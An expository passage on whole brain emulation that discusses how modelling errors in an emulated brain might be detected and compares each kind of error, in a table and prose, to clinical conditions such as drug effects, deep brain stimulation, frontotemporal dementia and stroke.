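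When one member of a family changes after a stroke, the others can still recognise the change. But if a company has modelled a type of neuron wrongly, every person it emulates will have the error, and comparing them will not reveal it. Comparing emulations from independent teams would be better, although the teams might rely on the same mistaken textbook.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest another check, in which researchers generate an artificial network whose wiring they know exactly, make virtual slices of it, and see whether the reconstruction software recovers the wiring. This would catch tracing errors that affect every scan, but not a wrong theory of how neurons behave, because the artificial network contains no real neurons to test the theory against.

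Comparisons between versions also can't show which version is faithful. For that, the builders would need a record of how irritable the original was.

### Which patients are the best guide?

No single group of patients resembles every kind of emulation error. The most useful comparison depends on what has gone wrong:

| Error in the emulation | Closest condition | Next closest | Poor guide |
|---|---|---|---|
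| Receptors too sensitive or too weak throughout the brain | Dopamine or serotonin drugs | Deep brain stimulation | Stroke |
| One region too active or too quiet | Deep brain stimulation | Temporal lobe epilepsy | Diffuse axonal injury |
| One type of neuron modelled wrongly | Early bvFTD | Dopamine or serotonin drugs | Stroke |
| Many scattered wrong connections | Diffuse axonal injury | Silent infarcts | Deep brain stimulation |
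| A missing block of tissue | Surgery or stroke | Tumour | Dopamine or serotonin drugs |
| Wrong rules for learning | None is close | Prefrontal damage in infancy | Stroke in adulthood |

Drugs are the best match for a receptor error because they act throughout the brain. Deep brain stimulation acts more locally, so it better matches a fault in one region. In epilepsy, the tissue produces the abnormal activity itself, as a faulty model would, but scars and years of seizures complicate the comparison.

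Early behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is the best match for an emulation error in one type of neuron, but the neurons die instead of malfunctioning, and the damage spreads. By the late stages, the disease is a poor guide to the effects of any error that stays constant.

Diffuse axonal injury breaks scattered connections, as tracing errors can, but tracing software can also add connections that never existed, which no common injury does. Silent infarcts are scattered too, but each one kills every cell in a small area.

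Some of the most famous patients had surgery or strokes, which are the best comparison for losing part of the scan, an unlikely mistake. The drugs' effects resemble a much more likely mistake, but the evidence that they change character is weaker.

Wrong learning rules have no good clinical equivalent. Patients injured in infancy may never learn how to treat other people, but an emulation would start with an adult's knowledge and might lose it or learn the wrong things afterwards. Linssen and Koene suggest that low-quality emulations could develop mental disorders not found in nature. Wrong learning rules seem a likely source of such disorders, which a psychiatrist relying on experience with patients might not recognise.
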